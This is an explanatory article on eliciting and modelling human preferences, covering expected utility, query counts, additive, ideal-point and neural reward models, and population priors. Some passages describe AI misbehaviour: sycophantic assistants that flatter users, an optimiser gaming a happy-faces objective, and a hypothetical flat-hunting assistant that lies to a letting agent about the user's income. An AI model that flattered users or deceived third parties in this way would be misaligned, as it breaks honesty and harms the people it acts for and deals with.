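# Learning to predict human preferences when people cannot state them for every case

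## Preferences, outcomes and the learning loop

Preference elicitation means asking a person questions to learn what they prefer, usually so that someone else or a computer program can make or recommend a decision for them. It is part of the field of preference learning, in which researchers fit a model to a person's answers, ratings or past choices and then predict how that person would judge things they have never seen. Economists and decision analysts worked on the problem long before recommender systems or AI assistants existed.

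Someone looking for a flat can compare two flats side by side but cannot rank in advance every flat that might come on the market. One response is to build a model from the few judgements the person can give, use it to predict the rest, act on the predictions, and correct the model as the person gives more answers. Most of the vocabulary for describing this process comes from decision theory, where some familiar words have narrower meanings than in everyday speech.

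### Outcomes, preferences and utility

An outcome is a complete description of what would happen, as far as it matters to the person. It has to be complete because people mostly care about results, and the same object can lead to different ones. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), whether someone prefers a batch of wood to a crate of bricks depends on whether she wants to keep warm or build a shelter. *Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation* (Chajewska, Koller and Parr, 2000) uses a model of prenatal testing in which an outcome specifies five things: the type of test, the health of the fetus, whether the woman loses the pregnancy, what she knows about the fetus, and whether she later has another successful pregnancy. The model has more than 70 outcomes, even after excluding combinations that are impossible or very unlikely.

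A preference is a person's ranking of one outcome above another. It is comparative, so "she likes large flats" does not state a preference. It also belongs to someone, so it differs from the claim that one outcome is better than another. A partial preference concerns a single aspect. For example, a tenant can prefer one flat for its location and another for its size. Her choice between them should depend on the preference she holds after taking every aspect into account.

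Utility is a number given to each outcome so that preferred outcomes get higher numbers. Nineteenth-century economists used the word to mean a quantity of pleasure. Modern decision theory starts from preferences and uses the numbers only to represent them. Any numbers in the right order can represent a plain ranking, so 3, 2, 1 works as well as 100, 2, 1. When outcomes are uncertain, the order is not enough, because a person deciding whether to risk a good flat for an excellent one needs to know how much better the excellent one is.

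Decision theorists use gambles to determine how far apart outcomes are in utility. They assign utility 1 to the best outcome and 0 to the worst, then offer the person a choice between an intermediate outcome for certain and a lottery that yields the best outcome with probability *p* and the worst otherwise. The intermediate outcome's utility is the value of *p* at which she is indifferent between the two options. This method, called the standard gamble, goes back to von Neumann and Morgenstern's work of 1944.

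With the numbers on that scale, the value of a risky decision is its expected utility, the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. In the notation of Boutilier (2002), in *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems*, a decision *d* leads to outcome *s* with probability Pr_d(*s*), and

EU(*d*, *u*) = Σ Pr_d(*s*) · *u*(*s*), summed over all outcomes *s*.

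Suppose a tenant has a 60% chance of getting a flat with utility 1.0 and otherwise gets one with utility 0.2. Her expected utility is 0.6 × 1.0 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.68, so a guaranteed flat with utility 0.7 is slightly better.

All this assumes that a person's preferences are complete (for any two outcomes, she prefers one or is indifferent) and transitive (if she prefers X to Y and Y to Z, she prefers X to Z). Numbers assigned to outcomes cannot represent circular preferences. The standard example of such preferences is a stamp collector who prefers stamp A to B, B to C and C to A, and who will pay ten cents for each exchange she likes. A dealer can trade her round the circle indefinitely, collecting ten cents each time. Real people sometimes have circular or incomplete preferences, so a utility function is always an idealisation of the person it describes.

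### Choosing a flat for Ana

A preference model predicts which outcomes a person would prefer, including outcomes the person has never judged. It could be a single best-guess utility function. A more careful approach is to use several candidate utility functions and assign a probability to each. These probabilities are called the prior before the person answers a question and the posterior after they are updated on the answer. The posterior then serves as the prior for the next question.

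Suppose an assistant must choose a flat for Ana. Flat A is small with a short commute, Flat B is large with a long commute, and Flat C is a compromise between them. The assistant does not know whether Ana puts her commute or space first, and gives each possibility a probability of one half.

| Flat | Utility if Ana is commute-first | Utility if Ana is space-first | Expected utility at 50/50 |
|---|---|---|---|
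| A (short commute, small) | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.60 |
| B (long commute, large) | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.60 |
| C (compromise) | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.70 |

The features of each flat are known, and the only uncertainty is about Ana. The assistant can handle it like any other uncertainty, by averaging. Flat A has an expected utility of 0.5 × 1.0 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.60, and B has the same by symmetry. Flat C has utility 0.7 whichever kind of tenant Ana is, so if the assistant has to decide now, it should pick C.

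C is not Ana's favourite under either hypothesis, so an assistant that settled on one type of tenant and chose for that type would never pick it, and would do worse on average. But whichever type Ana is, C's utility is 0.3 lower than that of her favourite flat. This utility loss is a reason to consider asking her a question before deciding. C is the best choice on average only while the assistant is unsure of Ana's type, with the probability that she is commute-first between 0.375 and 0.625. An informative answer could move the probability outside that range.

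Chajewska and colleagues used the same rule with many more outcomes. Because expected utility is linear in the utilities, a system can average each outcome's utility across all the candidate functions and then choose as though those averages were the person's own utilities.

Averaging the utilities makes sense only if the two columns share a scale. A utility scale has no natural unit, so doubling every number in the space-first column would leave a space-first Ana's preferences unchanged, including her preferences among gambles. But the averages would become 0.70 for A, 1.10 for B and 1.05 for C, and the assistant would switch to B. One way to give the columns a common scale is to let 0 stand for ending up with no flat and 1 for getting her favourite, and to assume that the difference between those two matters equally to both possible Anas. Boutilier noted the problem in 2002 and suggested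 that uneasy readers think of utility as a sum of money. In a paper the following year, Boutilier addressed it directly and warned that decisions based on such averages are sensitive to how one represents the utility function.

### The five steps

The procedure that surrounds this calculation has much the same form across the field:

1. Start from a prior. For Ana it is 50/50. Chajewska and colleagues proposed learning it from the databases of patients' utilities that medical centres collect.
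2. Pick a query, such as a choice between two flats or a standard gamble.
3. Read the answer. People make mistakes, so Boutilier's version includes a probability that the user says yes when the truth is no, and the reverse.
4. Update the probabilities, raising those of the utility functions under which the answer was likely.
5. Act, or go back to the second step and ask again.

The last step needs a stopping rule. Chajewska and colleagues stop when the expected utility loss of the current recommendation falls below a preset threshold, and Boutilier assigns each question a penalty for the user's time and effort. Both rules let the system act long before it knows the whole utility function. For example, it has no reason to ask a patient how she feels about an outcome that cannot occur in her case, because her answer would have no bearing on her decision.

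Decision aids like the one for prenatal testing use the loop to shape a recommendation to one patient from that patient's answers. Recommender systems use it too. In *Preference Elicitation with Soft Attributes in Interactive Recommendation* (2023), the prior is a statistical profile of the user, which the system refines with each response. Developers of AI assistants use a version of the loop in training. People compare pairs of answers, and the developers use these comparisons to train a reward model, a preference model that gives each answer a score. They then use the scores to guide the assistant's behaviour. This method suits tasks with no correct answer to check against. Lambert's example in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* is deciding which of two chatbots wrote the better poem about an optimistic goldfish.

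A system can query a user without asking her a question in words. Boutilier remarks that any interaction with a user can carry some noisy information about her utilities, and many commercial systems rely on clicks and viewing time. Because these data are convenient, it is important to know what kind of fact about a person they record.

### What people say, what they choose and what is good for them

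People's words and choices are both evidence about their preferences, but either can mislead. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry describes a dinner guest, Erna, who politely declines the last apple in the bowl but would have taken it if there had also been an orange. Her choices seem to show that she prefers nothing to an apple and also an apple to nothing, because the record of them leaves out one outcome, being rude. The Stanford course *Machine Learning from Human Preferences* describes a senior professor with a light teaching load who writes 800-word peer reviews, and a postdoctoral researcher who writes 400-word reviews at midnight after a 60-hour week. A system that learns from behaviour might conclude that the professor cares more about reviewing, when the difference may come from how much time each has.

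Evidence on AI assistants shows a gap between what people say they want and what they choose. When asked what they want from AI, people mention truthfulness more than almost anything else. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) gave one language model several sets of instructions, ranging from putting accuracy first to putting agreement with the user first. After repeated pushback on factual questions, 81.9% of the accuracy-first version's answers were correct, compared with 8.7% of the most agreeable version's. Yet when 200 people each discussed policy questions with one of the versions, those who got the accuracy-first version rated it 3.66 out of 5 for respect, while those who got the most agreeable version rated it 4.47. These results do not show that people knowingly prefer falsehoods, because the study measured accuracy and approval on different tasks and the instructions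 changed the assistant's tone as well as its readiness to agree.

Ratings are still a kind of statement, but *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports an actual choice. After 500 people talked briefly with a flattering, a neutral and a challenging assistant, they picked the one they most wanted to continue with. The flattering one was picked by 54.6%, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who picked it tended to say it understood them best, but were no more likely than the others to say its advice was the most useful. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), a study of young adults, found a similar split in social media feeds. Feeds based on what participants said they wanted differed from the engagement-maximising feed even more than a random feed did.

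Neither what a person says nor what she chooses settles what would be good for her. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) distinguishes revealed preferences, which a person's behaviour displays, from informed preferences, which she would have if she were rational and knew the facts, and distinguishes both from her well-being. People choose things that harm them, through ignorance, addiction or impatience. People who have had little may also learn to want little, so that satisfying their preferences keeps them deprived. Even a fully informed person can want something that is bad for her. But anyone who decides that Ana's considered wishes are not good for her can be accused of paternalism.

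How far people's choices diverge from what benefits them depends on the setting. Participants in the experiments of *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) rated flattering answers about 9% higher in quality, although such answers harmed their judgement. In the experiment in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), by contrast, the model was measurably sycophantic, but its advice still improved people's accuracy on average, and there was little sign that users' choices favour more harmful flattery. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022) gives a theoretical reason to expect mixed results. In its mathematical model of media use, a platform observes only how long people stay. A change that keeps them longer can leave them happier or less happy, depending on the content, and the platform cannot tell which from time spent alone.

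For Ana, all three can differ. Suppose she tells the assistant that a short commute matters most, but she chose the larger, more distant flat on both of her last moves. Her statement suggests that she prefers A, while her past choices suggest B. She may have changed her mind, or she may have been unable to afford anything closer. The utilities in the table represent how Ana ranks the flats, all things considered, and both her statement and her past choices are evidence about that ranking. Whether two more years of long train journeys would be bad for her is a separate question, and her answers to the queries might not settle it even if they were all honest.

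## Why people cannot state a preference for every case

Ana can rank three flats in a minute, and an assistant that has her ranking has nothing left to predict. A preference model is worth building only where a person cannot give a full ranking, or can give one only at an unreasonable cost. People who build such models usually offer four reasons for thinking that this is the normal case:

1. There are too many outcomes to rank.
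2. Answering takes effort, and people make mistakes.
3. Some options do not exist yet when the questions come.
4. People find out some of their preferences only when they see examples.

They conclude that a system acting for someone has to predict most of her preferences from the few she can state.

### Where the argument comes from

The argument took shape in medicine. When Chajewska and colleagues wrote in 2000, clinicians often used a single "universal" utility function for all patients because a personal one required collecting too many numbers. As a result, prenatal testing was recommended to all women over 35. In the decision model, the best choice depended heavily on how a woman felt about miscarriage and having a child with Down's syndrome, so one rule could rarely suit everyone. Predicting a woman's utilities was a way to give her personal advice without an hours-long interview.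 Two years later, Boutilier extended the argument to any software that decides or recommends on a user's behalf, from shopping sites to clinical systems.

*The Value Learning Problem* (Soares, 2015) criticised the hope that programmers could write down a goal for a machine far more capable than they are. In 2001, Bill Hibbard had suggested training a program to recognise happy faces and voices, then building a machine to produce as many of them as possible. Soares objected that the machine would score highest by mass-producing animatronic dolls. If the programmers required real humans, it might drug them, and if they banned drugs, it would find another loophole. Nobody can write a formula by hand that picks out cats in a video, but a program can learn to do it from examples. Soares proposed that machines learn values in the same way, though he listed many unsolved problems with this approach.

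The computer scientist Stuart Russell turned the argument into three general principles for AI in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, and he restates them in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*. The machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences as far as possible, it starts out uncertain what they are, and human behaviour is its ultimate source of information about them. The machine has to start out uncertain because "we cannot necessarily articulate those values and needs". In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) counts commands, requests and even inaction as behaviour, so the evidence includes much more than answers to questions.

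Drexler (2018), in the conference talk *Reframing Superintelligence*, reached a similar conclusion by a different argument. He expected companies to build models of what people want anyway, if only to sell them things. A system planning an action could then give such a model a description of an event, and the model would predict whether people would care about it and whether they would agree that it was good or bad. *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) applied the argument to collective decisions in which the options are not fixed in advance.

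The medical version of the argument is mainly that there are too many possible outcomes to ask about and that answering takes effort. Soares, and Fish and colleagues, put more emphasis on options that nobody foresaw.

### How many answers a full ranking takes

In the prenatal-testing model, three attributes have three possible values each and two have two each, which gives 3 × 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 108 outcomes, including unrealistic ones. These outcomes form 108 × 107 / 2 = 5,778 pairs. A patient with transitive preferences does not have to compare every pair, because some answers follow from others.

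Jamieson and Nowak (2011) explain the limit of this saving in *Active Ranking using Pairwise Comparisons*. There are *n*! possible rankings of *n* items (*n* × (*n* − 1) × … × 1), and a yes/no answer supplies at most one bit of information, enough to halve the number of rankings still possible. A full ranking therefore takes at least log₂(*n*!) answers, which grows roughly like *n* log₂ *n*. For 108 outcomes, log₂(108!) is about 578.4, so the patient has to answer at least 579 questions. At ten seconds each, that takes over an hour and a half. Leaving out the unrealistic outcomes cuts the list to about 70, which still takes at least 333 questions.

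Someone facing a serious medical decision might put up with that, but each additional attribute multiplies the number of outcomes. Twenty yes/no attributes, which is not many for describing a flat, give 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 outcomes. Ranking them would take at least about 19.5 million answers, or six years of answering nonstop at ten seconds each.

Because the results of prenatal testing are uncertain, the patient also has to place each outcome on the utility scale. Measuring one utility to within a hundredth takes seven standard gambles, each halving the remaining range, so the 106 outcomes between the best and the worst require 742 gambles. Health economists deal with even more outcomes. The EQ-5D, a widely used questionnaire, describes health on five dimensions, such as mobility and pain. According to *EQ-5D population norms for England*, the version with three levels per dimension has 243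 possible health states, and the version with five levels has 3,125.

In Russell's account, people have preferences over complete futures, and the number of possible futures has no practical limit. *Can We Align AI by Having It Learn Human Preferences?*, a reader's summary of his book, describes his idea of a person choosing between films of whole lives she might lead. The reader objects that nobody could take in all the possible lives, and that even an enormous computer would have to simplify them.

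These counts assume that any ranking is possible, but real preferences usually have some pattern. Chajewska and colleagues point out that if the utility of an outcome is a sum of parts, each depending on only some of the attributes, 27 numbers describe it instead of 108. Jamieson and Nowak assume that the items have known positions on a map and that a person prefers whichever item is closer to her ideal point. On a map with *d* dimensions, the number of possible rankings grows only like *n*²ᵈ. For 108 outcomes on a two-dimensional map, their formula gives about 16.5 million rankings, which lowers the theoretical minimum from 579 answers to 24. They give the example of an optician, who finds a good lens among millions by asking "better or worse?" a handful of times.

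The optician can ask fewer questions only by predicting how the patient would judge lenses she has never looked through. This works only if her preferences follow a pattern. If they had none, her first 500 answers would be little help in predicting the rest, and a model would need about as many answers as a full ranking would. There are too many outcomes to ask about them all, but that doesn't guarantee that a few answers will be enough.

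### Effort and error

Measuring one person's utility for a single state of health can take a series of choices. In *Health-Related Quality of Life of Patients with Epidermolysis bullosa and Carers*, which concerns a disease that makes the skin blister, trained interviewers met members of the British public face to face in 2022 and began with warm-up tasks. For each description of a patient's life, the participant then chose between ten years in that state and a shorter time in full health. The interviewer varied the shorter time until the participant could not choose between the two, and repeated this procedure for every description. The utility is the shorter time in years divided by ten, so someone who regards seven healthy years as equal to ten years with the disease gives that state a utility of 0.7.

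The answers also contain errors. Chajewska and colleagues report that people need training before they can answer such questions, and that a significant percentage are still inconsistent afterward. Different methods can give very different utilities for the same person. Even within the standard gamble, the final number depends on the order in which the interviewer tries the probabilities. People answer most reliably when the gamble is clearly good or bad, and make most of their errors near the point of indifference, which the interviewer is trying to find.

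Different methods sometimes give similar results. *Disparities between Ophthalmologists and Patients in Estimating Quality of Life* compared a rating scale with the same trade-off between years for people with diabetic eye disease. The two methods gave similar averages for the 109 patients as a whole, but differed for those with the best eyesight. When ophthalmologists estimated the utilities, the methods differed significantly for most levels of vision. Perhaps people answer more consistently about a condition they live with. But similar averages can hide large differences for individual patients, so a system that advises one patient needs that patient's own figure.

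People who know what they want must also put it into a form that a program can use. Campigotto, Battiti and Passerini (2015), in *Learning Modulo Theories for preference elicitation in hybrid domains*, imagine an unusually clear-headed house buyer who wants to live near her parents, with a garden if there are no parks nearby, for at most €300,000. Someone still has to decide how many minutes away counts as "near" and how much the garden matters compared with being near her parents.

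A badly chosen question can lead people to state a preference they do not have. *Preference-based Search using Example-Critiquing with Suggestions* (Viappiani, Faltings and Pu, 2011) gives the example of a student who wants unfurnished housing but does not care whether it is a room, a studio or an apartment. When a website asks which of the three she prefers, she says "apartment" because apartments are the most likely to be unfurnished. The site then leaves out her best option, an unfurnished studio five minutes from the university.

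All this is a good reason to ask fewer questions, but it is a weaker argument for prediction than it seems, because the model learns from the same error-prone answers. Combining many answers partly cancels out random errors, but not a bias shared by all the answers, which the model will extend to cases the person never judged.

### Options that do not exist yet

People cannot rank an option that nobody has thought of yet. Fish and colleagues give the example of the 2016 Brexit referendum, which offered a choice between the status quo and a clean break with the European Union. Voters could not choose a compromise, even if one would have had much more support.

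Soares describes researchers who used an evolutionary algorithm to design an oscillating circuit. In a simulation containing every feature they thought relevant, the algorithm would have produced an ordinary oscillator. On real hardware, it produced a circuit that used the tracks on the circuit board as a makeshift radio to amplify signals from nearby machines. No list of acceptable designs, however long, would have covered this one. Such cases should arise more often with more capable systems, which are useful largely because they find plans their programmers never imagined.

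Many new options, though, only combine familiar features in new ways. A flat that comes on the market tomorrow has a commute, a size and a rent, so Ana's earlier answers about those are still relevant. Suppose instead that a landlord offers her a flat at half the rent if she will look after his elderly father. The assistant can infer little about that offer from her earlier answers. Prediction also works poorly here, because a model trained on commutes and floor areas has no more relevant information than a written rule does. Soares makes the same point about learned values, that training data can cover every dimension people think of and still leave out one that matters.

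Someone can tell Ana about the half-rent flat and ask what she thinks. Nobody can collect all her preferences in advance, because some options are unforeseen, but she can still judge a new option when someone shows it to her. Prediction becomes necessary when a system has to invent the options itself. Fish and colleagues wanted a process that could write new statements of opinion for a group to endorse. The possible statements are practically endless, so the process must estimate what people would think of a statement to determine whether it is worth writing.

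### Preferences that appear on seeing examples

People leave out preferences even when they have few options and plenty of patience. Viappiani and colleagues put a search tool for student housing online and recorded 63 people using it. Users first stated an average of about 2.3 preferences. Those who saw only the closest matches ended with an average of 3.04. The others also saw suggested flats that would become the best match if the user had a preference she had not mentioned. They ended with an average of 3.69 after about the same number of rounds.

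A second experiment tested whether the extra preferences led to better choices. Forty students each used both versions of the tool, then read all 100 offers and said which was best for them. In the group that started without suggestions, 45% had found their best flat after using the first version, and 80% after using the version with suggestions. Practice alone is unlikely to explain this, because in the group that started with suggestions, the figure fell from 72% to 67% after they used the version without them.

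In *Beyond expert users*, Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026) had 25 people imagine shopping for a sweater and asked each of them about ten features, such as price, neckline and material. Participants could answer at once, ask to see examples, or ask for an explanation. None answered all ten questions unaided. After seeing examples, they stated a preference in 85% of cases, and after an explanation in 75%. The type of help matters, because someone who does not know how two fabrics differ learns little from a photograph of each. The researchers counted any written answer as a preference, so the study does not show that the answers were stable or would have affected what people bought.

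The same researchers built a shopping test with simulated customers who start with only a few preferences and acquire more when the assistant shows or explains the right thing. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded 94.3% of the time when it received a customer's full preferences at the start, but only 27.6% of the time after five turns of conversation. The simulated customers were designed to be unable to state preferences they had not yet learned, so the result shows how much an assistant's success rate can fall if real customers are like that, but not how many are.

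Designers of writing tools call this difficulty the gap between recall and recognition. *DimSteer* (2026) observes that a writer may not think to ask for a less deferential message, but may realize she wants one when she sees a control for deference. People also learn from examples what is possible. According to *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026), people describing their ideal may combine features that rarely occur together. Seeing examples seems to add to people's preferences more often than it reverses them. In a study of 75 people writing with an AI assistant, *DiscoverLLM* (2026) found a genuine reversal of preference in only four conversations.

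This is strong evidence against relying on an interview before the search begins. It directly supports showing people examples, which a system could do without predicting anything. Prediction is useful for choosing which examples to show. In simulations by Viappiani and colleagues, random flats brought out far fewer hidden preferences than flats chosen based on what the user had already said.

### When something simpler is enough

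Although people cannot state every preference, Boutilier observed that a system can usually make a good decision with only part of the utility function, and that even relevant details may barely affect the choice. Finding the best of 108 outcomes takes 107 comparisons, because any outcome that loses once can be dropped. If only five flats are available, it takes four. A rough ordering may also be enough. Heckel, Simchowitz and colleagues (2018) found in *Approximate Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons* that allowing some mistakes in a ranking can drastically reduce the number of comparisons. Even where predictions are needed, their accuracy still has to be tested.

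Fixed rules are enough when the task is narrow and people can say completely what they want from it. Russell accepts a fixed objective for Go, but as a special case where the goals within the machine's scope can be specified completely and correctly. Rules also work well as filters. If Ana cannot pay more than a certain rent, the assistant should remove everything above it. Rules become dangerous when a capable system searches widely for whatever satisfies them, as with Hibbard's happy faces.

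A standard policy for everyone makes sense when people want much the same thing, when their differences would not change the decision, or when a single decision has to cover them all. A health service has to make that kind of single decision when it chooses which treatments to fund. *EQ-5D-5L value set for Norway* (Garratt, Stavem and colleagues, 2024) used interviews with a representative sample of Norwegian adults to produce one set of values for the whole country. Such a set suits a national budget, but it would be a poor guide to whether a particular patient should risk an operation. Prenatal testing for all women over 35 went wrong because it applied a common standard to a choice that women differ on and can each make for themselves.

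Often a person can simply choose, if the options are few enough to look through, she understands them, and there is time to ask her. The students in the housing experiment read all 100 offers and picked their favourite, and the researchers judged their software against that choice. Drexler expected people in charge of large decisions to insist on choosing for themselves. Strategy unfolds slowly enough for a system to offer them several plans with different trade-offs instead of guessing which they want. Choosing directly is harder when the outcome of each option is uncertain. A pregnant woman has only three testing options, but to compare them she has to weigh the probabilities of dozens of outcomes, and a model of her utilities could help her do that.

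A system has to predict what people want when their wishes differ in ways that matter and they cannot be shown the options. There may be too many options to look through, the system may have to invent them, or it may have to act before anyone can answer. Sometimes each decision is too small to justify a question, as when an assistant sorts hundreds of emails a day. Short lists often depend on prediction too. If 40,000 flats are on offer, a rule can remove those Ana cannot afford, but the system still has to guess which 20 of the rest to show her, and she cannot correct a bad guess about a flat she never sees.

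## What the model predicts and how it covers unjudged cases

An assistant that picks 20 flats out of 40,000 for Ana has to score flats she has never seen. The model's designer must decide what a score means and what pattern in Ana's preferences the model can rely on to score the flats she hasn't judged.

### Choice, utility and approval

A model can predict what a person would choose, how much utility an outcome has for her, or whether people would approve of a described action or event. These predictions often agree, so it is easy to train a model to make one of them and then use it as if it made another.

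Suppose Ana puts her commute first, and the assistant has an offer of Flat C that expires tonight. If it lets the offer lapse, it has an even chance of getting Flat A and otherwise must take Flat B. A model that predicts her choices perfectly will rank A above C and C above B, but this ranking doesn't show whether the assistant should take that risk. If the utilities of A, C and B are 1.0, 0.7 and 0.2, the gamble's expected utility is 0.5 × 1.0 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6, which is less than 0.7, so the assistant should accept C. If C's utility were 0.5, Ana would make the same choices between flats, but the assistant should gamble.

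Suppose the assistant could raise the chance of getting A to 90% by telling the letting agent that Ana earns more than she does. The gamble would then be worth 0.92, so an assistant relying on a model that covers only flats would lie. An approval model, given a description of the lie, would probably predict that people object to it. But it would help little in choosing between the flats, because most people would find all three acceptable.

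If Ana minds the lie, getting Flat A by deception is a different outcome for her from getting it honestly. A complete description of the outcomes would include that difference, so in principle her utility function covers the lie too. In practice, designers leave things out, and an approval model trained on a wide range of events may cover some of what they missed.

### Adding up the parts

The simplest way to reach unjudged outcomes is to assume that each attribute contributes a fixed amount of utility, whatever the other attributes are:

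*u*(*x*) = *u*₁(*x*₁) + *u*₂(*x*₂) + … + *u*ₙ(*x*ₙ)

The model assumes additive utility, so if Ana's answers about two flats show that cutting her commute from 40 minutes to 30 adds 0.1 to a flat's utility, it can apply the same 0.1 to every other flat. Twenty yes/no attributes describe more than a million possible flats, but an additive function can score them all with 21 numbers, one for each attribute and a constant.

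Braziunas and Boutilier (2007), in *Minimax regret based elicitation of generalized additive utilities*, state what an additive model assumes about a person: she must be indifferent between any two lotteries that give her the same chances on each attribute taken separately. Suppose one coin toss gives Ana either a large flat with a short commute or a small flat with a long one. Another gives her either a large flat with a long commute or a small flat with a short one. Both tosses offer an even chance of a large flat and an even chance of a short commute, so if Ana's utility is additive, she is indifferent between them. Someone who dreads ending up with both a small flat and a long commute would strongly prefer the second toss, which rules out that outcome.

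An additive utility model fails when attributes interact. Suppose a parking space is worthless to Ana if she can walk to work, but valuable if she has to drive. A nearby flat has utility 0.8 with or without parking, and a distant flat without parking has utility 0.1. From these three judgements, an additive model predicts that parking adds nothing, so the distant flat with parking also has utility 0.1, when its true utility might be 0.6.

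The remedy is to let attributes that interact share a term. Call the five attributes of the prenatal-testing model T (test), D (health of the fetus), L (pregnancy loss), K (what the woman knows) and F (later successful pregnancy). Chajewska and colleagues give an example of a structure with three terms:

*u*(T, D, L, K, F) = *u*₁(T) + *u*₂(L, F) + *u*₃(D, L, K)

The value of a later pregnancy can now depend on whether the woman lost this one, and her feelings about a loss can depend on the health of the fetus and on what she knew. The three terms need tables with 3, 2 × 3 = 6 and 2 × 3 × 3 = 18 entries, so 27 numbers replace 108 separate utilities. In *Utilities as Random Variables* (2000), Chajewska and Koller report that interviewers in this field covered about ten outcomes an hour. At that rate, 108 outcomes would take almost 11 hours and 27 would take less than three.

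This structure assumes that the woman is indifferent between lotteries with the same chances on each group of attributes. This assumption is weaker than the additive one, but overlapping groups make the questions harder to write. Pregnancy loss appears in two of the tables, so one can move part of its utility from one table to the other without changing any total. Only 23 of the 27 numbers are therefore independent, and an individual entry has no meaning that a patient could report. Braziunas and Boutilier solve this by asking about one group at a time while holding the other attributes in any overlapping group at reference values. For example, an interviewer could ask the woman to compare combinations of loss and later pregnancy while assuming a particular diagnosis and state of knowledge. A few questions about complete outcomes then put the groups on a common scale. Most of the questions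 involve only a few attributes, which helps because people struggle to compare outcomes that differ on more than five or six.

Larger groups can represent more kinds of preference, but each answer then helps predict fewer unjudged outcomes. If all five attributes go into one group, the table has 108 entries again and can't predict the woman's preferences about outcomes she hasn't judged.

### Distance from an ideal

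Some attributes have a best level, with too much as unwelcome as too little. Ana might want about 70 square metres and prefer 60 to 95, because a larger flat costs more to heat. The ideal-point model that Jamieson and Nowak used can represent this, because it ranks options by how close they are to her ideal on a map of features. *Metric Learning from Limited Pairwise Preference Comparisons* (2024) traces the idea to Coombs in 1950. If *a* is Ana's ideal, a general version is

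*u*(*x*) = −(*x* − *a*)ᵀ *M* (*x* − *a*)

where *M* is a table of numbers that sets how much each departure from the ideal matters. Once the model has located *a*, it can rank any option with a known position on the map.

*As you like it* (2018) contrasts ideal-point models with models that multiply each feature by a fixed weight, in which more of a good feature is always better. It also cites evidence that ideal points describe behaviour more accurately. With ordinary straight-line distance, the features cannot interact. *Simultaneous Preference and Metric Learning from Paired Comparisons* (Xu and Davenport, 2020) therefore learns the distance matrix *M* from the person's answers along with her ideal point. A flat that is too small can then count as less bad if it is also closer to work than she needs.

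The extra flexibility means that one person must answer more comparisons. With ten features, the ideal is ten numbers, but *M* has 55. *One for All* (2022) shows that if many users share the same *M* and differ only in their ideals, the number of comparisons each must answer grows in proportion to the number of features instead of its square. Sharing *M* is a strong assumption, because two tenants who both want 70 square metres may differ greatly in how much they mind getting 60.

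### Neural networks and language models

All these structures need a list of attributes. A neural network can start from the option itself, such as the text of a flat advertisement or a chatbot's answer, and turn it into a long list of numbers, φ. A simple preference model then takes a weighted sum:

*r*(*x*) = *w*₁φ₁(*x*) + *w*₂φ₂(*x*) + … + *w*ₖφₖ(*x*)

Training adjusts the weights, and often the network too, so that options people chose tend to score higher than those they rejected. The model gives a new option a score close to those of options the network represents similarly, on the assumption that such options deserve similar scores.

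φ usually describes each option with far more numbers than the person has given answers. In *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026), the network described each option with 4,096 numbers, and each participant made 20 choices. The paper gives the example of a student who chose Brown University over Penn State. People assume that she wanted small classes, not a university that comes earlier in the alphabet, but standard training treats every difference between the options as an equally plausible reason.

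The researchers narrowed the possibilities by having a language model write reasons for choosing one option or the other, condense them into ten named dimensions, and score options on each. For films, these included emotional depth and humour. They then located each dimension among the 4,096 numbers and fitted a participant's preferences using only those ten. In two pre-registered experiments, 450 people judged moral dilemmas and 449 chose between films. For participants who only made choices and gave no other feedback, the ten dimensions predicted choices left out of the fitting better than ten random directions, by 8.1 percentage points for dilemmas and 6.8 for films. Much of the benefit may come from using a few sensible directions, named or not, since for films the ten directions along which the options varied most did about as well as the named ones.

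Another way to learn from only a few answers per person is to share φ across people and learn only the weights separately. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) treats each part of φ as a base reward function that scores an answer in one respect, and gives each user her own weights. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) recommends many shared parameters and few personal ones, so that the model can adapt quickly to a new user. The model can learn a person's preferred trade-off between the shared functions from little data, but no choice of weights can represent a preference for something that none of the functions measures.

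A language model can also predict a person's preferences without training on her answers. The designer gives the model a description of her, such as her age, job and past statements, and asks which option she would choose. The model estimates P(choice | description, options). This assumes that people who fit the description resemble her in the ways that affect the choice, and that the model's training text reflects how they choose. Both assumptions need testing against real choices. The description can include anything, so the designer does not have to decide in advance which attributes matter.

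### Priors from other people

Before Ana answers anything, the assistant needs some view of what tenants tend to want. One source is a record of other people's utilities.

Chajewska and Koller built such a prior from a study at a prenatal diagnosis centre in San Francisco. They used the answers of 51 women who had each judged 22 outcomes, and treated the outcomes nobody had asked about as missing. Their model assumes that the population contains several types of women. Each type has its own way of grouping the attributes, and the weights *w* of a woman of type *t* follow a bell curve in many dimensions:

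*w* ~ N(μₜ, Σₜ)

Here μₜ holds the average weights for the type, and Σₜ describes how much individual weights vary and which of them vary together. These correlations let the model use an answer about one outcome to help predict the weight on another. If women who especially dread a miscarriage also tend to care more about a future pregnancy, the model uses one woman's answer about miscarriage to adjust its estimates for both.

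The researchers compared models with one, two and three types. Models with three types fitted best, and models that grouped the attributes differently for different types fitted better than those with a single grouping. This is some evidence that a single formula would misdescribe part of the population, though the researchers considered the sample too small to establish the true structure. In tests on artificial data, estimates that used the prior were closer to the true weights than estimates from a person's answers alone. An interviewer can also use the prior to identify someone whose answers are very unusual and check for a mistake.

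A prior like this has the same limits as the sample it was built from. The centre recruited women who attended a counselling session and had not yet chosen a test, and women who never go to such sessions may feel differently. Chajewska and Koller also mention evidence that people who have experienced an outcome tend to give it a higher utility than people who only imagine it. A prior built from patients could therefore be inaccurate in a system that advises people who are still healthy, and vice versa.

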